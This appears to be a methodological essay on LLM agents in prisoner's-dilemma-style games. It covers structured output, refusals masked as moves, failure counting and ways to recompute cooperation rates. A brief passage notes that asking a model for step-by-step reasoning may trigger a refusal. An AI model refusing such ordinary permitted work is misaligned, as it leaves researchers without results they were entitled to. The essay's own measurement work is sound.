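A model generates text in order, so written reasoning can influence a move only if it comes before the move. In the network experiment by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, the prompt specified JSON with the "choice" field before the "reasoning" field. Unless the model had reasoned privately beforehand, it chose GREEN or BROWN first and then wrote a justification, so these explanations are weak evidence of why an agent cooperated.

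Putting the reasoning field first in the schema doesn't always make the model write it first. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a page of its developer documentation, Claude writes all required fields before any optional ones, so an optional "reasoning" field listed before a required "move" field still comes after the move. Marking both as required keeps the intended order. According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, every field must be required, and the output follows the order of the schema.

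Gemini used to return the fields of a structured output in alphabetical order. Castillo, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, tried 100 random schemas and found this every time. "Action", "bid", "choice", "contribution" and "move" all come before "reasoning" in the alphabet, so a researcher using any of these names would have unintentionally got the decision first. Checking a few raw replies is enough to catch this.

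Anthropic warns that a field asking for the model's step-by-step thinking may also trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

It is usually better to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer. There are three common ways to do this:

- The model reasons in a separate thinking stage, and the mask applies only to the visible reply. Claude's structured outputs work this way.
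- The model reasons in its visible reply, and the mask switches on when it writes a particular token. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, this added fewer than 15 tokens.
- The model answers freely, and a second request converts the answer into the required format.

Lee and colleagues found that the two-request method significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. A thinking stage helped in 43 and hurt in 11. Nguyen and colleagues tested six Qwen models on joining the last letters of names, and five did better when they reasoned freely first than when they reasoned inside JSON. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 68.9%, although a larger model converted its output to JSON.

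Free reasoning also lets the researcher catch a refusal that the mask turned into a move, because the visible text will contradict the recorded move. If the reasoning is hidden, nobody will notice the refusal. Any schema for a game in which refusals matter therefore needs a "no move" option. The prompt has to explain the option, because a mask doesn't transfer the probability of "I'm sorry" to a value called "decline".

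### What can still go wrong

| Type of failure | What constrained decoding does about it |
|---|---|
| Malformed structure | Prevents it in nearly all finished replies |
| Truncation | Doesn't prevent it |
| Illegal move | Prevents it only if the schema includes the rule |
| Parser miss | Makes it rare |
| Refusal | May turn it into a move, though providers signal some refusals separately |
| Service error | Doesn't prevent it, and can add errors about the schema itself |

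Constrained decoding wouldn't have helped Kimi K2 Thinking, which ran out of tokens before it began its visible answer. A model can also run out of tokens partway through the JSON. Ordinary masking checks that a legal ending exists, without checking that the model has enough tokens left to reach it. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, by Dang, Song and colleagues, gives the example of a model that keeps opening new brackets until it reaches the token limit. In the paper's test with JSON function calls, replies generated with ordinary masking satisfied the schema about 95% of the time. Also blocking tokens that would make the reply too long to finish raised this to 100%.

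The mask can block an illegal move only if the schema can express the rule against it. OpenAI's schemas can set a minimum and a maximum, so a researcher can limit a contribution to between 0 and 20. Anthropic's can't, but the researcher can list the 21 allowed numbers instead. Rules that depend on the history, such as *TERMS-Bench*'s ban on lowering a bid, are harder to enforce because the harness would need a new schema every turn, and Anthropic's service takes extra time to compile each new one. A schema that allowed only an empty price with "accept" could have prevented the forfeited acceptance in the freight market.

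Blocking an illegal move doesn't reveal which legal move the model would have chosen. Suppose a model has 20 units to contribute but starts to write "25", and its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. After "2", the mask blocks "5", so the model can only stop or add a zero, and the harness records a contribution of 2 or 20. Without the mask, the harness would have received an illegal 25 and could have prompted the model again with the limit.

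The parser can still miss a clear move, because Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of values listed in a schema. If the schema allows "Keep all", the model might return "Keep All". A parser that requires an exact match would reject it, and the harness might then substitute a default action.

OpenAI and Anthropic still let through what they describe as safety refusals. OpenAI returns them in a separate field, and Anthropic returns its usual refusal status with text that may not fit the schema. A response that there is too little information, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's when asked to judge a donor, might not trigger either signal, and the model would then have to choose an option. OpenAI also warns that a model may invent values to fit the schema when the input is unrelated to it, and suggests telling the model what to return in such cases.

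### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured how often models cooperate with and without constrained decoding under the same prompt. The closest experiments vary how much a model reasons. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models played a prisoner's dilemma after learning how similar the other player was to them. With high reasoning effort, Gemini switched abruptly from defection to cooperation at 50% similarity, while with low effort the change was more gradual. A format limit that cut reasoning short might therefore matter most when the model is close to switching between defection and cooperation.

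A direct test should use open-weight models, because the researcher can then switch the mask on and off without changing anything else. Anthropic's service adds its own format instructions whenever a developer supplies a schema, so a comparison there would change both the prompt and the decoder. The models also need mixed preferences, because a mask could hardly change the moves of a model that always makes the same choice. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), for example, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 100% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it answered without reasoning, regardless of history length.

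The researcher would give each model the same set of game histories under four conditions:

1. The prompt asks for a move in any form, and the model answers freely.
2. The prompt asks for JSON, and the model answers freely.
3. The prompt asks for JSON, and a mask enforces it from the first token.
4. The prompt asks for JSON, but the model reasons freely before the mask switches on.

Fixed histories prevent one altered move from affecting later ones, so the researcher can measure the effect on single decisions before running whole episodes. The output limit in every condition should be high enough that almost no reply reaches it. People should read the free replies, or at least check a sample, and code each as cooperation, defection, refusal or something else. About 1,570 independent replies per condition give the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points around a cooperation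 rate of 50%, at the 5% significance level.

Comparing the first two conditions would show the effect of asking for JSON. Comparing the third condition with only the legal replies in the second would isolate the effect of the mask. If the cooperation rates differ, the mask is changing the choice between moves. If they match but many of the unmasked replies were refusals, the mask is hiding failures. If they match and nearly all the unmasked replies were legal, the mask is harmless for that model and game, but mostly unnecessary.

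## What should a study report, and how can it test its conclusion?

Sensible limits, retries and a well-designed schema reduce the number of failed replies, but some usually remain. A study must therefore report how many remained and check whether its conclusion depends on how the harness handled them. Both are easy if the harness kept the right records and often impossible otherwise.

### Which failures to count

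The count should start from requested moves. A requested move is one decision that one player has to make in the game, however many attempts it takes. Suppose a harness requests 1,000 moves and allows up to three retries for each.

| Count | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requested moves | Decisions the game needed | 1,000 |
| First-try failures | Moves whose first reply failed | 60 |
| Retries | Extra requests sent after a failure | 110 |
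| Final failures | Moves still missing after the last attempt | 15 |
| Default actions | Final failures for which the harness entered a move | 12 |
| Dropped moves | Final failures after which the harness dropped the round or stopped the episode | 3 |

The retries recovered 45 of the 60 moves, so the valid share is 0.985, provided the parser read the successful replies correctly.

Many papers publish only one failure figure, and its meaning depends on the denominator. In *GameWorld*, the test on browser games described earlier, Ouyang and colleagues define the invalid-action rate as

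IAR = 1 − (valid actions / proposed actions),

with both totals summed over all runs. Their harness ignores an invalid action and goes on to the next step, so each proposed action should correspond to one requested move. In a harness that retries, every failed attempt is another proposed action. The models in the example made 1,110 attempts, of which 985 gave a legal move, so the invalid-action rate is 11.3%. Yet only 6% of moves failed on the first try, and 1.5% were missing at the end.

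A single move that needs many retries can distort an invalid-action rate calculated over all attempts. The poker simulator described earlier once needed 55 retries for one fold. If the other 99 moves in a run of 100 had succeeded on the first try, the invalid-action rate would be 35%, even though every move eventually succeeded. Studies that retry should therefore report the first-try and final failure rates separately, both as shares of requested moves.

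### Why one overall rate isn't enough

A study should also break down each count by cause, model, condition and round. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a study of how single models combine evidence into a probability, gives a breakdown by cause. A model called Luna had 11 final failures, nine refusals and two truncations. The harness repeats a request once after a network or server error, but never after a refusal, a truncation or an unreadable answer. In those cases it records the prior probability and flags it.

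Models can fail for different reasons in the same experiment. In *MAEBE* (2025), a study of groups of models that discuss questions together, 24.9% of the replies from Google's model were empty or irrelevant, while 23.9% of Llama's went off topic. The other models had few unusable replies. A larger output limit might have reduced the empty replies but probably not Llama's off-topic ones, and a single exclusion rate would have hidden this difference.

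Failures can also cluster in one condition. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested how agents describe faults in the software tools they use, and excluded 84 of 480 runs, none of them from a GPT model. Of the 84, 37 came from the condition in which a tool returned malformed output, largely because Llama models kept retrying after an unrecognised error code.

Averages can hide clusters like these. The overall invalid-action rate in *GameWorld* was 0.8%, although GLM-4.6V's was 8.3%. In the clock task of *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, no condition had an average default rate above 3.18%, but one trial reached 37.9%. The maximum across cells (combinations of model and condition) is useful to report beside the average.

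A count of zero can be misleading if it covers only the trials that the researchers kept. In another task of the same study, all 112 retained trials had no default actions. The researchers had started with 135 trials, found no usable observations in 23, and excluded four more for long gaps or missing replies at important points. They replaced those four with valid trials. They report all these numbers, so a reader can see that a fifth of the original trials failed.

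### Raw replies and flags

Counts are only as reliable as the parser that produced them, so researchers also need the raw text of every attempt. Albayaydh and Zhao could find the agreements their parser had missed only because they had logged full transcripts for that run. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found extraction errors in its data, used a script to correct them from the stored replies, and published the uncorrected values so others can check the corrections.

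The table of moves should flag every default action and give its cause and the number of attempts. Without the flag, a reader with the raw text would have to parse the whole dataset again to find the default actions. The table should also show whether later prompts included the default action as if the player had chosen it, because that determines whether a partner could have retaliated against it.

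*Byzantine Cheap Talk* flags its excluded rounds and releases the raw logs. It doesn't state how many rounds were excluded, which would have taken one sentence, but a reader can estimate the number. The study ran 720 trials of five rounds with four players, which makes 14,400 decisions, and it analysed exactly 14,400 passages of reasoning. So there were probably few or no parsing failures, unless some of those passages came from replies without a readable move.

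### Seven ways to recompute a result

Researchers can use the flags to recompute a cooperation rate under different treatments of the failed replies. The treatments below start with the data as stored.

| Analysis | What it assumes | Does it remove retaliation? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use all moves as recorded | The default action is a fair description of what a failed reply amounts to | No |
| 2. Leave out failed moves | Failure is unrelated to the intended move | No |
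| 3. Leave out every episode with a failure | Episodes without failures resemble the rest | Yes, within an episode |
| 4. Keep only the rounds before any player's first failure | Those rounds are representative of the game | Yes, within an episode |
| 5. Recode every failure to the opposite move | No failed reply contained the default move | No |
| 6. Compute best-case and worst-case bounds | Nothing about the failed replies, but the rest of the history counts as given | No |
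| 7. Reweight valid moves by the predicted chance of failure | The recorded information explains why replies failed | No |

The third analysis can discard a lot of data. If two players each fail in 2% of rounds, independently, about 67% of ten-round episodes contain no failure. At 5%, the share drops to 36%. Longer games lose the most episodes, and if hard situations cause failures, the remaining episodes will be the easy ones. In tests where players change partners and see each other's records, retaliation can also spread into episodes that had no failures of their own.

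In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, the harness scores the current round after an error and then stops the game between those two agents, so no later prompt contains the default action. The main analysis leaves out every pair with an error, and a second analysis includes all available data from those pairs.

The fourth analysis keeps more data, but mostly from early rounds, when cooperation is often highest. Researchers should therefore compare models over the same rounds. They also have to cut each episode at the first failure by either player, since a model may retaliate for its partner's missing reply.

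For the seventh, the researcher estimates the chance that a reply is valid from facts known before the model answered, such as the round number and the partner's last move. If πᵢ is that chance for move i, the corrected rate is

sum of 1/πᵢ over valid cooperative moves, divided by the sum of 1/πᵢ over all valid moves.

If half the replies in a situation fail, each valid reply counts twice. The method becomes unreliable when very few replies are valid. In Kimi K2 Thinking's last five rounds, for example, at most 9% of replies contained any text, so each reply with text would have had to represent at least 11 moves.

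### Two rankings, one of which reverses

A small invented dataset shows how these analyses can disagree. Models X and Y each play four ten-round episodes of the prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat program. C means cooperation, D means a defection the model chose, and a question mark means a failed reply, which the harness records as a defection.

| Model | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 |
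|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | CCDCCCCDCC | CCDCCCCDCC | CCDCCCCDCC | CCDCCCCDCC |
| Y | CCCCCCCCCC | CCC?CDCDCD | CCCCC?CDCD | CCCC??DDDD |

X defects twice per episode without provocation. Y plays tit-for-tat and never defects first, so every D in its rows is retaliation that a default action triggered. In episode 4, two parsing failures in a row cause both sides to defect until the episode ends.

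The researchers also test both models with a second prompt that stresses winning. Under this prompt, X alternates between cooperation and defection (CDCDCDCDCD) in every episode. Suppose Y's results stay the same.

| Analysis | Y, either prompt | X, first prompt | X, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. As recorded | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2. Failed moves left out | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3. Episodes with failures left out | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
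| 4. Rounds before Y's first failure | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 5. Failures recoded as cooperation | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 6. Bounds | 0.68 to 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 7. Reweighted by round | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

In the fourth row, X's rates cover the same rounds as Y's. In the last row, each valid reply from rounds 4 to 6 counts 1.5 times, because all of Y's failures occur in those rounds and 8 of the 12 replies there are valid.

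Under the second prompt, Y's lowest figure is above X's highest, so Y ranks as more cooperative whichever row is used for each model.

Under the first prompt, X leads in five of the seven rows, but this ranking is wrong. Without the failures, Y would have cooperated in every round, which we know because the example is invented. The two analyses that remove retaliation correctly put Y ahead. The bounds appear to confirm X's lead, since Y's best case is still below 0.80, but they count Y's nine retaliatory defections as its free choices.

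Rankings can also reverse without retaliation. If X had cooperated in 28 of its 40 moves (0.70), it would rank above Y in the recorded data but below Y once the failed moves were excluded. The bounds would show that the ranking is uncertain, because 0.70 lies between Y's bounds of 0.68 and 0.78. A tipping point is more precise: Y would rank first if more than one of its four failed replies had contained cooperation.

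In a real study, one clean episode would be very weak evidence for preferring Y. Moves within an episode depend on one another, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole episodes, as Pechon-Elkins and Chun do in their corrected analysis. When the third and fourth analyses disagree with the others and little data is left, it is better to fix the cause of the failures and rerun the games.

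### When the direction of the bias is known

Researchers sometimes have to defend a result without most of these records. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, each of five models played the prisoner's dilemma against itself, with the payoffs stated as penalties. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the incentives unchanged, so a player who cared only about the penalties should cooperate equally often at every factor.

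The cooperation rate varied for all five models. The gap between a model's highest and lowest rate was 0.081 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.095 for Qwen3 235B, 0.190 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 0.243 for GPT-5.4 Nano and 0.636 for Grok 4.20.

The harness's default is defection, so it can't have created the cooperation the researchers found. A defection recorded by default might, however, have made the partner slightly more cooperative, because Qwen was about 10 percentage points less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. But Qwen was about 75 points more likely to cooperate after cooperating itself in the previous round. If it treated a default action as its own choice, the overall effect would almost certainly still be less cooperation.

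The study's main claim, however, is about differences between factors. The researchers argue that if failures had increased with the penalties, the defaults would have narrowed the smallest gaps instead of creating them. That argument holds for a model that cooperates more at higher stakes, such as GPT-5.4 Nano, but Qwen cooperated slightly less at higher stakes, so extra false defections there would have widened its gap. If a model really cooperated equally often at every factor, uneven failures would create a false gap.

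Whether this could have happened depends on the failure counts. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the researchers kept a record of every decision. The model made 800 decisions in each of 50 combinations of language and factor, and none needed a retry or a default, so parsing failures contributed nothing to its gap. For the other four models, the only limit on defaults is the 2% ceiling mentioned earlier. An automatic check flagged any collection run above that ceiling but didn't stop it, and the paper doesn't give the number of decisions in a run.

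If one run covered all 40,000 of a model's decisions, 2% would be 800 decisions. Each of the 50 combinations of language and factor has 800 decisions, so every move in one combination could have been a default without triggering the flag.

Or suppose a model cooperated 45% of the time at every factor, and all 800 defaults fell among the 4,000 decisions at one factor. Its recorded rate there would drop to 0.36, creating a gap of 0.09, which is larger than Claude's and almost as large as Qwen's. If each run instead covered a single factor, a 2% default rate could directly shift a cooperation rate by at most 0.02, and both gaps would remain. Grok's gap is far too large to come from defaults in either case.

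The failures were probably not so concentrated. The models used only about two output tokens per decision on average, which leaves little to truncate or misread, and Gemini had no failures. The researchers also put the least weight on the smallest gaps. Still, repeating the games with a log of attempts would be a cheap way to check, since at list prices Qwen's entire set cost $13 and Claude's $34.

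### What other studies publish

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* instead excludes the whole trial if the parser can't find one of the option labels in a reply, which also removes any retaliation within that trial. The paper reports a failure rate of under 1% but doesn't break it down further.

A 1% ceiling on failures is enough to support some of the paper's claims. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of 70 percentage points. If each model had lost 1% of its trials, and all of those trials would have narrowed the gap, the difference would still be about 68 points. But the paper also describes the gap as 48-fold, and under the same assumptions that ratio would fall to about 28, mainly because GPT-5 Nano's rate would rise to 2.5%. A study therefore needs a much lower failure rate to support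 a ratio with a very small denominator than to support a difference.

The larger of the study's two designs should have produced 54,560 trials, but the counts for its 16 models add up to 47,969. Parsing failures below 1% can't explain a shortfall of 12%. The researcher may not have run some of the trials, which would be harmless if the omissions were unrelated to behaviour, but the paper gives no reason. Researchers can prevent this kind of doubt by reporting how many trials they planned and how many they analysed, with a reason for each loss.

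Existing guidelines cover part of what a reader needs. GUIDE-LLM, a reporting checklist for behavioural research with language models, includes how researchers handled formatting errors and empty responses, and whether they excluded any data. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* includes a completed copy, and reports that the researchers discarded lists of the wrong length instead of guessing, and that 33 ratings and 39 choices are missing. But the checklist item is for a description of the procedure, so a study could satisfy it without reporting failures by model and condition.

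*TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for research on public administration, asks authors to explain how they parsed and cleaned a model's output, and warns that omitting this hides how often models fail to comply. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), written for political and social scientists, urges researchers to publish both successful and failed attempts. The minimum it asks them to report includes the date, the full prompt and the token limit. Knowing the token limit would help readers recognise when it was too low for a reasoning model.

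None of these guides was written for repeated games, where the round in which a failure occurs and whether other players can see it matter as much as the total number of failures. Nobody seems to have surveyed how often multi-agent studies publish their failure counts. Practice varies widely among the examples here, but we can't tell from them what is typical.

### Choosing the main analysis in advance

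The seven analyses of model Y gave rates from 0.68 to 1.00. A researcher who chose among them after seeing the results could justify either ranking under the first prompt. Before the games begin, researchers should therefore choose the main analysis, the exclusion rule, and the failure rate that would trigger a rerun.

A study of outcomes should use all moves as recorded. A study of dispositions can leave out failed moves if the games have one round and few failures, but for a repeated game it also needs the fourth analysis.

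Exclusion rules work best when someone could apply them without knowing the result. One rule in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* excludes any trial with five consecutive turns without a valid response, which leaves little room for judgement. If researchers discover a fault only after the games are over, they can publish the old and new analyses together. Pechon-Elkins and Chun plot cooperation on one chart both as recorded and with only valid replies counted, so a reader can see what the correction changed.

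### Does exclusion reward unreliable models?

Leaving out failures can distort a comparison between models, because a model that fails on the hardest prompts is scored only on the easier ones, while a reliable model is scored on all of them. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* may have this problem. Its results for the Llama models come only from runs in which they didn't get stuck, while its results for the GPT models come from all their runs. Exclusions can distort a comparison when they are concentrated in certain models, yet the paper cites this concentration as a reason its comparison isn't distorted.

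In *M3-BENCH*, Xie and colleagues score an episode with a missing or invalid action as zero rather than excluding it. Missing reasons and missing messages also score zero on their respective scales. Suppose one model completes 85% of its episodes and averages 0.80 on those, while another completes all of its episodes and averages 0.70. The first model ranks higher if failed episodes are excluded (0.80 to 0.70) but lower if they score zero (0.68 to 0.70).

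Scoring a failed output as zero discourages unreliability but makes a low score harder to interpret. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale's communication score of 58.0 in the most complex games could reflect poor messages, missing messages or both. Recording a failure as a defection can raise the model's payoff, so it isn't an equivalent penalty.

A fairer comparison uses only the situations that both models answered, such as the same rounds with the same histories. This stops a model from gaining by skipping hard prompts, but it doesn't show how either model would behave in the situations one of them missed. A study should report the share of valid moves beside every cooperation rate, so that readers can distinguish a rate of 0.80 based on 85% of a model's moves from one based on all of them. If a model's valid share is below a minimum set in advance, the study can publish the failure rate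 and leave the model out of the ranking. For a repeated game, that minimum should be well above the 50% that Pechon-Elkins and Chun used.
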